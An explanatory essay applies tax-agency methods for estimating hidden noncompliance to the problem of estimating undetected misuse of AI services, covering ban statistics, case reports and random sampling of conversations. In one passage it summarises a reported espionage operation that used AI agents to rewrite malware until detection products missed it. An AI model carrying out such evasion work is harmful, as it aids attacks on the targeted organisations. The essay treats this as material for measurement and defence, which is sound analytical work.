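# Measuring hidden AI misuse with the methods of tax agencies

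## The tax gap and the problem of counting hidden violations

Tax agencies and companies that run AI services both enforce written rules against people who have reasons to hide what they are doing. They see only the violations they catch and have to guess at the rest. The number caught is a poor basis for that guess because it rises both when more people break the rules and when the enforcer hires more examiners, buys better software or starts looking in a more promising place.

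In fiscal year 2025, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, identified $4.5 billion of tax fraud, which the IRS (2025) announced as an increase of 111.8%. In the same year, the money the agency collected through audits fell 35%, from $10 billion to $6.5 billion, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. As measures of how much Americans cheat on their taxes, the two figures conflict. Staffing is a fairly obvious explanation for the fall in audit revenue. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* puts examination and collection staff at 20,098 at the end of fiscal 2023, 27,217 a year later and 19,612 the year after that. Over the same period, audit revenue rose 41% and then fell 35%. Tax cheating is unlikely to have followed the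 same pattern.

Enforcement results are also a poor guide to when crimes happened, because they are recorded in the year the case ends, which may be long after the offence. The cases that the IRS showcased for fiscal 2025 included the sentencing of a couple over a 2016 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Bitfinex and a money-laundering case against TD Bank covering 2019 to 2023. Gagnon's *IRS Says Financial Crimes Surged Nearly 16% in 2025* nevertheless reports an increase in identified crimes as an increase in crimes committed.

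Assigning investigators to other work can also lower the number of tax investigations, even if taxpayers comply no better than before. From May 2025 to March 2026, the IRS lent criminal investigators to immigration enforcement and to policing task forces in Washington and Memphis. The agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reported in *Criminal Investigation's Support of Other Federal Agency Task Forces* (2026) that this work took 353,000 hours, enough to start and finish about 313 tax investigations. TIGTA found no notable drop in the number of investigations opened, so the effect on the count may have been slight.

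### The gap and its parts

Tax agencies get around this by estimating total noncompliance, both caught and uncaught. The gross tax gap is the difference between the tax legally owed for a year and the tax paid voluntarily and on time. The net tax gap is what remains unpaid after late payments and enforcement. The IRS (2024) projected a gross gap of $696 billion for tax year 2022, about 15% of the tax owed. It expected to recover $90 billion eventually, leaving a net gap of $606 billion. These were still the latest official numbers in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

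The gross gap has three parts, and the IRS has much better information on some than on others. Underpayment, $94 billion, is tax that people reported on time but did not pay on time. The agency's own records show both the reported amount and the payment, so its staff can mostly just add it up, as the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains. Nonfiling, $63 billion, is tax not paid on time by people who filed late or never filed. The IRS has no timely return from these people, but it can work out roughly what they owed from the forms that employers and banks send it about their income. Underreporting, $539 billion, is tax understated on returns that arrived on time. A return that leaves out half of a plumber's cash jobs looks much like an honest return from a less busy plumber. Underreporting is therefore the part that needs audits, and it makes up 77% of the total.

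The makeup of enforcement revenue differs from the makeup of noncompliance because enforcers disproportionately catch violations that are easy to catch. *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (Erb, 2026) reports that $81.8 billion of the fiscal 2025 total came from Collection, the function that pursues tax already assessed but still unpaid. Anyone who inferred the makeup of noncompliance from these figures would conclude that most of it consists of people reporting their taxes correctly and then not paying. The categories do not line up perfectly, since some of the debts being collected began as audit findings, but that conclusion would still be close to the reverse of the truth.

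The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also includes inadvertent failures to comply in the tax gap, so fraud needs its own estimate. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) put the annual loss at between $116 billion and $304 billion, including detected fraud, undetected fraud and evasion in the shadow economy. The $4.5 billion that criminal investigators identified in fiscal 2025 is about 1.5% to 4% of that. The comparison is rough because the years differ and other parts of the IRS also stop fraud, but no plausible adjustment would make the amount caught a good estimate of total fraud.

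The tax gap is an amount of money, and a few very large evaders can account for a lot of it. Prevalence, by contrast, is the share of all returns (or accounts, or conversations) that contain a violation, whether or not anyone caught it. The arithmetic below concerns prevalence, which is simpler and easier to apply where violations have no dollar value.

The IRS estimated the $539 billion without auditing a sample of 2022 returns. For the largest component, individual income tax, it took compliance rates estimated from audits of 2014–2016 returns and applied them to the amounts people reported for 2022. When it released the figures, the IRS said that the growth of the gap reflected a larger economy and changing sources of income, "not a change in taxpayer behavior". For underreporting, however, the method assumes that behavior did not change. Because it scales the gap with reported income,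 the projected gap would have shrunk if taxpayers had begun hiding more and reporting less. The 2022 figure is therefore a reasonable guess at the size of the problem, but it cannot be used to tell whether the problem is getting worse.

### Why audits of suspicious returns cannot be scaled up

The IRS closed 497,621 audits in fiscal 2025 and recommended $26.8 billion of additional tax, according to its *Compliance presence*. These audits provide a lot of information about who breaks the rules, which raises the question of whether their violation rate can be applied to all taxpayers.

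Most of the value of an ordinary audit programme lies in choosing the right people to audit. An agency opens an operational audit when a return looks suspicious or lucrative, and the IRS notes that such audits tend to show more noncompliance than the population at large, which statisticians call selection bias.

Suppose a country receives a million tax returns and 10% contain a violation. The tax agency audits the 1,000 most suspicious returns and finds violations in 60% of them. Assume for now that its examiners make no mistakes. Even then, applying the 60% rate to all returns gives 600,000 violations, six times the true figure of 100,000. Counting only the violations found gives 600, which is too low by a factor of more than 160.

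The size of the distortion follows from a short formula:

rate among audited returns = population rate × (chance that a violator is audited ÷ chance that any return is audited)

The agency audited 600 of the 100,000 violators (0.6%) and 1,000 of the million returns (0.1%), so the formula gives 10% × (0.6 ÷ 0.1) = 60%. To calculate the 10% from the 60%, the agency would need to know what fraction of violators it audited. That requires knowing the total number of violators, which is what it was trying to find.

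The 1,000 audits found 600 returns with violations and 400 clean ones, and left the other 999,000 unexamined. The violation rate for the whole population could therefore be anywhere from 0.06%, if all the unaudited returns are clean, to 99.96%, if all of them contain violations. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how suspicious returns differ from the others.

Changes in the number of violators caught are no more reliable a guide to the true violation rate than the number itself. If the agency buys better selection software and its hit rate rises from 60% to 80%, it will catch 800 violators in 1,000 audits instead of 600, even though the population has not changed. If the agency keeps its old software and a new scheme that the software does not recognise doubles the true rate to 20%, it may still catch about 600.

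The IRS bases its estimates for estate tax and small corporations on operational audits, using a statistical model to offset the bias. It warns that such methods introduce their own estimation error. For individual underreporting, the largest component of the tax gap, it relies on random audits.

### What random selection fixes, and what it leaves

A random audit examines a case chosen by chance with a known probability. In the example, the agency would randomly draw 1,000 returns from the million. Each return has a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection, so each audited return represents 1,000 returns. The audits would find about 100 violations, giving an estimate of about 100,000 among all the returns. The estimate varies by chance, but in 19 draws out of 20 the estimated rate would fall within about two percentage points of the true 10%. Larger samples reduce that error. Some returns can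 have a higher chance of selection than others, as long as the agency knows each return's probability.

The lottery works because guilty and innocent taxpayers are equally likely to be picked, so the unknown ratio in the formula becomes one. But random audits are a bad way to catch people. A thousand of them find 100 violators and examine 900 innocent taxpayers, whereas the same number of targeted audits found 600 violators and examined 400 innocent taxpayers. An agency under pressure to bring in money will always be tempted to target its audits instead.

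Random selection also doesn't correct for violations that examiners miss. If examiners find only half of the violations in the random sample (a detection rate of 50%), they will count about 50 and estimate a violation rate of 5%, and nothing in the results will reveal the error. The IRS corrects for missed violations, and GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that this correction nearly doubles the agency's estimate of individual underreporting.

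Taxpayers also adapt to how they are audited. A random sample measures what they did under the checks they expected at the time. Once they learn that the agency is auditing differently, some will start to comply, and others will move their income to where they think examiners are less likely to look. An accurate estimate for one year can therefore mislead about the next, and publishing it may contribute to the change in behaviour.

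A random sample, however large, can only include cases on the list it is drawn from, which statisticians call the sampling frame. A sample of filed tax returns, for example, misses everyone who didn't file. The IRS has no reliable method for estimating what nonfiling corporations owe, and its tax gap estimate excludes most illegally earned income.

### Misuse of AI services

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run AI models on their own computers and let users send requests to them through a chat window or from the users' own software. Each company has a usage policy that forbids certain uses, such as writing malicious software or running scams. Misuse means that a user, whether an individual or an organisation, breaks that policy. Misbehaviour by the AI models themselves is a separate subject.

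Providers commonly run automated classifiers over conversations, have staff review some of the flagged ones, and ban accounts. This is equivalent to a tax agency's operational audits. The classifiers select conversations that look suspicious, so the violation rate among them cannot be applied to all conversations. The number of bans depends on how hard the provider looked as well as on how much misuse there was. Developers mostly publish counts of this kind.

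The IRS uses filters similar to these classifiers to stop identity thieves from claiming other people's refunds. The filters selected about 7.5 million returns over two years, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS stops billions in identity theft refunds*. The agency keeps adjusting the filters' criteria and thresholds, and TIGTA noted that the changes also catch more legitimate returns. The number of flagged returns can therefore jump because there are more thieves, because the filters have improved, or because they flag more innocent people. An AI provider that retunes a classifier has the same difficulty interpreting its own flag counts.

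Tax agencies estimate the violations they miss by auditing at random, adjusting for what examiners overlook, and studying how people respond when they learn they may be audited. Could the same method produce a believable estimate of undetected misuse of AI services when users adapt to monitoring?

Unlike an AI user, a taxpayer files a declaration. An examiner works out the correct figures, and the violation is the difference between those and the declared ones. Often a third party has already supplied the correct figure. The IRS compares returns with the forms that employers and others send in, and it closed 987,460 cases through this matching in fiscal 2025. Third-party reporting has a large effect on honesty. Taxpayers report wages, which employers also report, with 99% accuracy, while income with little or no third-party reporting has a net misreporting rate of about 55%. These figures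 come from *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* by Johnson, who used to run the agency's research division.

Unlike taxpayers, AI users don't file a report of what they will use an answer for, and no employer or bank sends the provider information about it. A reviewer therefore has no declaration to compare with the truth, and must use the text of the conversation and whatever the provider knows about the account to judge whether the user broke the policy.

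## What AI developers count and publish today

AI developers publish the number of accounts they ban and descriptions of some of the worst users they caught. They also sample ordinary conversations, though mostly to study things other than misuse, and outside researchers have collected their own sets of conversations.

### Banned accounts

Every six months, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the number of accounts it has banned. The first count, published in February 2025, was 1.1 million for the second half of 2024. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half. The latest count, published in July 2026, was 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

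| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans of Claude users probably don't track misuse. They fell by more than a third in early 2025, doubled over the next six months and then grew almost eightfold. It is especially hard to believe that misuse fell in early 2025, when people were quickly taking up AI.

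Each total combines several quantities that Anthropic does not publish separately:

accounts banned = accounts that break the rules × share of those that Anthropic catches + innocent accounts banned by mistake

Ignoring mistakes, if 3 million accounts broke the rules in each half of 2025, Anthropic would have caught 23% of them in the first half and 48% in the second, and the doubling would be entirely due to better detection. If Anthropic instead caught 23% in both halves, the number of violating accounts would have risen from 3 million to 6.3 million. The published totals fit both scenarios equally well. Even if the number of violating accounts did double, prevalence would be unchanged if the total number of accounts had also doubled.

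The count may also now include bans under more rules than before. In its report for early 2025, Anthropic named only its Usage Policy as grounds for enforcement. Six months later, it also named its consumer and commercial terms of service and its policy on supported regions. Its help pages say that opening an account from an unsupported location can lead to a ban, so the total can include someone who only used Claude for homework. Anthropic may have counted these bans all along and changed only the wording. Because the totals aren't broken down by reason, outsiders can't tell how many of the 11.4 million bans were for misuse, or for which kinds.

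Changes in detection are easier to see in Anthropic's child-safety figures, which are partly broken down by detection method. For the first half of 2025, the company reported 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. It found them by hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known abuse images. For the second half, it listed classifiers alongside hash matching and reported 5,005 pieces of content. In the first half of 2026 it submitted 15,079 reports. Of these, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for abuse images not yet fingerprinted, which hash matching would miss however many users uploaded them.

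The new classifier explains only a small part of the rise, though. Hash matching alone produced 12,614 reports in 2026. That could reflect more offenders, more users overall, or a larger database of known images. The unit also changed from pieces of content to reports, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Other kinds of misuse raise the same problem. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic describes its classifiers as Claude models that it has prompted or trained to detect specific types of violation, and says that several can run at once. Adding a classifier can therefore raise the total number of bans.

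Appeals provide some limited information about mistaken bans. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about one for every ten appeals, compared with one for every thirty in the previous six months. Its bans may have become less accurate, or its staff may have become more willing to admit errors. Only about 3.5% of banned accounts appealed, and they were not a random sample. An innocent customer who relies on Claude for work has a strong reason to appeal, while a scammer with 200 accounts can open another instead. If Anthropic catches the new account, that adds another ban to the total.

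### Case reports

Developers also publish detailed accounts of particular operations they disrupted. Anthropic's latest, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. The cases fall under cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (here, illicitly using Claude's answers to train another model).

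In one case, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware and then rewrite the malware until it went undetected. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel WiFi to infect guests' devices. Microsoft had published a report on that method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch, so evidence for this part of the operation comes from two companies.

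Reports like this are good evidence that a type of misuse exists and of how it works. They can also show that one determined user may do more damage than thousands of ordinary rule-breakers, which a total of banned accounts does not show. But Anthropic chose these cases as "the most notable and novel threat activity" it had found, and it warns that they "aren't typical misuse". A rise from ten cases one year to twenty the next could mean twice as many serious operations, twice as many investigators, or a longer report. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish case reports too, but no collection of disrupted operations can show how much misuse there is.

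Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources as the ways it finds cases. A case that starts with a partner's tip is probably one that Anthropic's own tools had missed or not yet caught, so the share of such cases would help estimate the company's detection rate. The estimate would be very rough, because partners mostly notice attacks on themselves and their customers, and neither they nor Anthropic would notice an operation that left no visible victim.

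Larger collections of cases have the same problem. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking the cyber-related parts of its Usage Policy between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how they orchestrate AI, and no longer in their technical skill. But automated safeguards or investigators had caught all 832. If the most skilful attackers are also the best at avoiding detection, a study of caught accounts will understate how much skill matters.

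The absence of cases is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models in the period, apart from one case of distillation, and it points to safeguards that greatly reduce what the models will do for an attacker. That may well be the explanation, but Anthropic would have found the same thing if attackers had misused the models and hidden it successfully.

Some misuse is attributed to the wrong party. Anthropic also describes criminals stealing companies' API keys, the credentials that let software use a paid AI account. It suspects they belong to the ShinyHunters extortion group. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A count of violating accounts would record the customer whose key they stole as the violator.

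### Samples of real conversations

Developers can also sample at random from all their users' conversations, as a tax agency does with returns. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an academic collaboration with Anthropic, used 249,834 randomly sampled conversations from the Claude.ai website. The researchers studied such things as how much was at stake in a task, how people responded to Claude's work and how polite they were, but they did not measure misuse. The study still shows that drawing a large random sample is not the main obstacle to measuring misuse. The sample covered only consumer chats on the Free, Pro and Max plans, so it would have missed any use of Claude through an API key, including a stolen one.

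OpenAI has used samples of this kind to estimate how often its models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used a new model's responses to real conversations to predict how often that model would misbehave after release. These predictions were better than ones based on conversations selected for being adversarial. Such conversations have the same selection bias as operational audits.

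In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (June 2026), Sheahan and Carroll tested whether outsiders could do this without OpenAI's private data. They drew about 100,000 conversations at random from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They had five OpenAI models each write a new final answer to every conversation, and used one of the five, GPT-5 Thinking, to judge the answers in 19 categories. They then compared the resulting rates with OpenAI's best estimates from its own traffic, which were based on roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

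The public data worked better than one might expect from chats that were two or three years old. Predicted rates were off by a factor of about 3.6 on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a problem doubled between one model and the next. Errors were about 37 times as large for six categories that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works through long tasks as for the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and contains little work of that kind, but several of the attackers in Anthropic's case reports relied heavily on such work.

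The bigger problem for estimating misuse is that the judge graded the model's answers in every category. Eight of the 19 categories are faults of the model, such as inventing facts. The other 11 concern sensitive or disallowed content, including violent wrongdoing, hate and biological risk, and sound much closer to misuse. But if a user asks for help with a poison and the model refuses properly, the answer is fine, even though the user may have broken the policy by asking. If a fraudster gets the model to write a polite letter to a pensioner by claiming to be her nephew, the answer may also look fine. If OpenAI trains a model to refuse more reliably, the rate of bad answers will fall while the same people keep trying.

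The study also shows how easily random samples can miss rare events. One bad answer in 100,000 conversations is a rate of 0.001%, but a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one only if the true rate is about 0.003%, or three in 100,000. Some of the most serious misuse could be much rarer. Suppose one conversation in a million involves a real attempt to make a biological weapon. A random sample of 200,000 conversations would contain no such attempt about four times out of five, yet a service that handles a billion conversations a month would have a thousand such conversations in that time.

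OpenAI faced a version of this difficulty in October 2025, when it published estimates of how often ChatGPT users have conversations that suggest a mental-health crisis. The estimates concern user welfare, not misuse, but when any event is this rare, a classifier that is only occasionally wrong can produce more false alarms than there are real cases.

### Conversations collected outside the companies

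All the production figures above come from the companies themselves. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the computer scientist Anka Reuel told Guo, in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Reuel and Shayne Longpre lead the AI Observatory, which tries to provide one. Their team combined seven existing datasets into a collection of 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025, between about 5,000 people and 52 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. They labelled the conversations by features such as topic, purpose and sensitive content.

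Anthropic uses a filter to pick out work-related conversations for its economic research. In the project's best-known result, the Observatory team applied the same method to its own collection and found that it would drop 48% of the conversations, according to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026). Many of the dropped conversations were on subjects where one would look for misuse. Harassment and hate appeared in 27.5% of them, compared with 5.66% in Anthropic's analysis, and sexual content in 16.7%, compared with 2.4%.

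The filter is part of research on AI and the economy, where leaving out private chats is reasonable. Anthropic's misuse classifiers are a separate system, so the finding doesn't show that Anthropic overlooks half of what its users do. Nor is a conversation about hate necessarily misuse, since the user may be a historian or a victim. But nobody should treat a company's report on how people use AI as a survey of how they misuse it, because the conversations most relevant to misuse may have been removed before the analysis began.

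The Observatory can't fill the gap itself, because its conversations are not a random sample. They come from people who agreed to share them, and people planning a crime have an obvious reason to refuse. *ShareChat* (2025) calls the effect of asking for consent in advance "observer bias". If this were the only problem, one could treat the Observatory's figures as a lower limit on sensitive use.

But some of the datasets probably err in the other direction. WildChat's creators offered free access to OpenAI's models through a public website, and *Trust No Bot* (2024) cautions that this may have attracted people with sensitive or disallowed requests. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that some WildChat users shared personal and sensitive information even though they had agreed to publication. Another of the seven sources, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from websites where visitors test and compare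 models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that this setting attracts many adversarial and explicit prompts, many of which may come from people who want to see what the model will do.

The datasets differ even in ordinary uses. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) applied the Observatory's categories to three of its sources and found people looking for information in 33.5% of WildChat conversations, 42% of LMSYS conversations and 57.8% of conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users chose to share. Any overall figure therefore depends on how many conversations the team took from each source. A statistician could correct for this if they knew each conversation's probability of being included, but nobody knows how likely a given ChatGPT user was to end up in WildChat.

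Collecting more conversations in the same way would not help much. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, well over a hundred times as many as the Observatory has. They come from a panel of 73,852 people in the United States who opted in. It is a much better source on what Americans ask ChatGPT about, but people who commit fraud are no more likely to join a large panel than a small one. Random samples of a provider's own traffic don't depend on volunteers, and Anthropic has begun to let a few outside institutions study its usage data.

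### The missing estimate

One published number does resemble a tax gap. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate comes from the company's S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Like the tax gap, it measures money, so it can't be converted into a share of accounts or conversations. It may also include customers whose only violation was their location. Most importantly, it covers undetected misuse only if Anthropic also checked customers it had no reason to suspect, or adjusted for the violators it missed.

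None of this evidence is an estimate of the misuse that a developer failed to detect. OpenAI's work on its own traffic comes closest, because it starts from ordinary conversations rather than suspicious ones. To turn it into an estimate of misuse, OpenAI would have to judge what the users in those conversations were trying to do, then measure how often those judgments were wrong.

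## How a random audit sample is drawn and how large it must be

Tax agencies have drawn random samples of returns for decades. The statistics are fairly simple, but thorough audits are expensive, so agencies have repeatedly cut their samples. Serious misuse of AI is probably much rarer than misreported tax, so an AI provider would need to examine far more cases than any tax agency does.

### Drawing the sample and weighting the results

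The agency starts with a list of all returns filed for a year. It sorts them into groups, called strata, using facts it already has, such as income and whether the taxpayer is self-employed. Then it draws returns at random within each stratum. A return's chance of entering the sample, called its inclusion probability, can differ between strata but must never be zero.

Examiners then have to audit every return in the sample. The *Enquiry Manual* of the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, tells staff never to reject a random case because it looks low-risk. Dropping the returns that looked honest would make the estimated violation rate too high. The manual also tells staff to work random cases exactly like cases chosen for risk, and to make no distinction between the two when dealing with the taxpayer. A taxpayer who knew that the audit was random might reasonably conclude that the agency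 had no evidence against them.

Finally, the agency divides each finding by the return's inclusion probability and adds up the results:

estimated number of violations = sum over all audited returns of (yᵢ ÷ πᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if return i contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't, and πᵢ is the return's inclusion probability. The sum is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Dividing it by the number of returns filed gives the prevalence. To estimate unpaid tax, the agency lets yᵢ be the unpaid tax on return i.

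Suppose the million returns in the earlier example came from 900,000 employees and 100,000 self-employed people. Violations appear in 5% of the employees' returns and 55% of the self-employed people's returns, or 10% overall. The agency audits 500 returns from each group, and its examiners make no mistakes.

| | Employees | Self-employed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns filed | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
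| Random audits | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Inclusion probability | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 200 | |
| Violations found | 25 | 275 | 300 |
| Estimated violations | 25 × 1,800 = 45,000 | 275 × 200 = 55,000 | 100,000 |

The weighted estimate is correct. Without weights, the agency would conclude from 300 violations in 1,000 audits that 30% of returns contain one, three times the true rate.

Auditing so many self-employed people hardly changes the precision of the overall estimate. The margin of error is about plus or minus 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for 1,000 audits drawn from the whole population. But it makes the estimate for the self-employed much more precise. An unstratified sample would contain only about 100 of them, and the margin for their violation rate would be 10 points instead of 4. If the agency cared only about the overall rate, it would do best to audit about 800 employees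 and 200 self-employed people, for a margin of 1.5 points.

Weighting can't correct for a group the agency never samples. HMRC's *Undisclosed foreign income in Self Assessment by UK residents, 2018 to 2019* compared people's tax returns with data on their foreign income from other countries. The two sources agreed for 77% of the people HMRC could trace, and HMRC assumed they had all complied. It made random enquiries only among the other 23%, found that 16% of them had broken the rules, and estimated that 4% had done so overall. If 2% of the people it assumed to be honest were hiding foreign income in some other way, the overall figure would be about 5%.

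HMRC's assumption was reasonable because an outside record supported those returns. An AI provider that sampled only flagged conversations and assumed the rest were free of misuse would have no comparable outside record.

### The American programme

For many years, the IRS measured compliance through the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program. Examiners checked every line of each sampled return, and even honest taxpayers had to produce records for every entry. The last such study covered about 50,000 individual returns for 1988. According to GAO's *Tax Administration* (2002), the IRS planned a study of more than 150,000 returns for 1994, including companies and partnerships, but cancelled it before the audits began. Congress, the press and taxpayers had objected to the burden, and the study would have been expensive.

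The audits had also helped the IRS choose whom to audit in its ordinary enforcement work. In the year before it introduced selection formulas based on them, 46% of its enforcement audits led to no change in the tax owed. The share was about 19% for 1994 returns, then rose to 24% for 1998 returns, while the IRS was still using formulas built from 1988 data. Targeted audits get worse without random audits, so the money that random audits bring in directly is only part of their value.

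The replacement, the National Research Program, began with returns for 2001. The IRS planned to draw 49,251 returns from about 129 million, in 30 strata defined by income and type of taxpayer. It needed only 26,830 of these for the precision it wanted. It added most of the others to improve its selection formulas, which required many returns with large errors. For wage earners and investors with incomes of at least $1 million, for example, 29 returns were enough to meet the precision target, but the final design had 716.

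The IRS also made the audits less thorough. Examiners first looked at earlier returns, reports from employers and banks, and public records of property, cars and boats. The agency expected to accept about 8,000 returns on this evidence without contacting the taxpayer and to settle about 9,000 by letter. Examiners would question about 30,000 taxpayers in person, mostly about the lines that the agency couldn't verify any other way.

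This saved a lot of work but could miss violations that a full audit would find. The IRS therefore planned line-by-line audits of 1,683 returns, 561 from each of the three groups, to correct for any bias in the less thorough reviews. An AI provider could similarly give a large sample a quick review and a random subset of it a much more thorough one.

GAO gives the size of the sample in each later year. The number for 2001 is a little below the plan.

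| Tax year | Returns in the sample, per year | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | First sample of the new programme |
| 2006 | 12,800 | The IRS began combining three years for each estimate |
| 2007–2014 | 12,500–14,200 | No major changes |
| 2015 | 14,200 | The IRS collected extra data on a health insurance tax credit |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Temporary cut to save money during a redesign |
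| 2017 | 4,000 | Fewer examiners, changes in tax law and a new method for finding the smallest adequate sample |
| 2018 | 4,000 | No change |

The change in 2006 reduced precision only slightly, because three years of about 13,000 returns make a combined sample of 39,000, but each estimate now described a three-year average. The cut to 4,000 returns a year had a larger effect, because three years then make a sample of only 12,000. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so it is about 1.8 times as wide with 12,000 returns as with 39,000, if everything else stays the same.

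The IRS doesn't publish margins of error for its tax gap estimates, so readers can't see this loss. It told GAO that a combined margin is difficult to calculate because the total is built from different methods. Since 2019 the IRS has used AI models to help select the sample.

### Random audits in other countries

HMRC (2026) estimates that 6.4% of the tax due in the UK in 2024–25, or £59.2 billion, went unpaid. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) attributes £17.3 billion of this to small companies' corporation tax, or 44.6% of what those companies owed. HMRC bases the small-company estimate on random audits, which it calls random enquiries. In the latest year with audit results, 2022–23, 55% of small companies' returns understated the tax due.

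These figures are based on very few audits. TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* (2026) counts 337, and the tax lawyer Dan Neidle puts the number at about 330 a year for some two million companies. Neidle's *Cash is our preferred method of payment* (2026) gives HMRC's 95% range for the unpaid tax as £10.9 billion to £28.3 billion, while TaxWatch gives a range of £9 billion to £23 billion.

A sample of 330 audits is large enough to estimate the share of incorrect returns, which was 55% with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Unpaid tax is much harder to estimate because a few companies may owe far more than the rest. If every company had the same chance of selection, each audited company would represent about 5,900 others, and one that had hidden £100,000 of tax would add almost £600 million to the national estimate. An AI provider would have the same problem if it tried to estimate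 the harm from misuse instead of its prevalence.

When a population is much larger than the sample, precision depends almost entirely on the number of audits, and the percentage audited hardly matters. This applies to TaxWatch's complaint that HMRC audits only 0.007% of small businesses, a figure that also includes many businesses that aren't companies and don't pay corporation tax.

TaxWatch also quotes a comparison by CenTax, a British research centre on tax. Denmark's sample was 350 audits, for a business population a tenth the size of the UK's. The Danish and British estimates should be about equally imprecise if businesses vary to a similar degree in both countries, even though Denmark audited a much larger share of its businesses. A sample of 4,500 audits, the size of Canada's, would make the British margin of error less than a third as wide.

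Tax agencies often make up for small samples by combining years. HMRC smooths its small-company figures with a rolling average, as Neidle points out. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) calculates how often reviewers amend a return and by how much, separately for small companies and for individuals in business, then applies the averages to everyone in the group. The ATO's *Methodology* (2024) allows up to three years of audits in each year's estimate. Combining years makes the estimates steadier, but a sudden change in behaviour then takes years to show up fully. A three-year average would be close to useless for AI misuse, which can change within weeks when a new model or a new trick appears.

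A bigger sample can't correct for changes in how the audits are done. The share of small companies' returns that HMRC found to have understated tax rose from 20% in 2018–19 to 55% four years later, far too large a rise to be chance. But HMRC also improved how it carried out and recorded its checks during that period. It says it can't reliably separate the effect of better measurement from a change in behaviour, and it urges caution in comparing the earlier years with the later ones. An AI provider would have the same problem if it replaced its reviewers, or the model that assists them, halfway through a series of audits. It could avoid some of this by having the old and new reviewers examine the same conversations for a while.

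Random audits mostly cover people and small businesses. HMRC once ran a much larger random audit programme for Self Assessment, the system in which people file their own income tax returns, than it now runs for companies. The National Audit Office (2010) examined around 5,000 closed random cases for each of the three years from 2002–03 to 2004–05. The programme left out partnerships with five or more partners. To account for them, HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2024) assumes that the share of tax at risk is similar for large partnerships and everyone else.

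The Australian Taxation Office uses random enquiries for individuals, small businesses and small pension funds, and a model for large corporate groups. Large companies are few and vary widely, so a small random sample would reveal little about them. AI providers also have some very large business customers, and might do better to examine all of them than to sample them at random.

### How many cases rare misuse requires

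Suppose a provider draws n conversations at random and the true share that contain misuse is p. In 19 samples out of 20, the estimate will fall within this distance of the truth:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A margin of two percentage points is fine when p is 10% and worthless when p is 0.1%. For rare events it makes more sense to set the margin as a fraction of the rate itself. If the provider wants to be within 20% of the true figure, the margin has to equal 0.2p. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives:

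n = 3.84(1 − p) ÷ (0.04p)

| True prevalence | Cases to examine | Violations the sample should contain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 384 | 77 |
| 1% | 9,504 | 95 |
| 0.1% | about 96,000 | 96 |
| 0.01% | about 960,000 | 96 |
| One in a million | about 96 million | 96 |

The last column shows that a provider needs to find somewhat fewer than 100 violations, whatever the prevalence. When violations are rare, finding that many means examining a huge number of innocent cases. Tax agencies can use small samples because incorrect returns are common. HMRC's 330 audits are four times as many as this formula requires for a rate of 55%. A provider that examined 330 conversations when the true rate was 0.1% would have a 72% chance of finding no misuse at all.

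An audit needs to find about a hundred violations in each policy category. A sample large enough to measure scams well might contain no attempts to make a biological weapon, and a combined rate for the two categories would reflect scams almost entirely.

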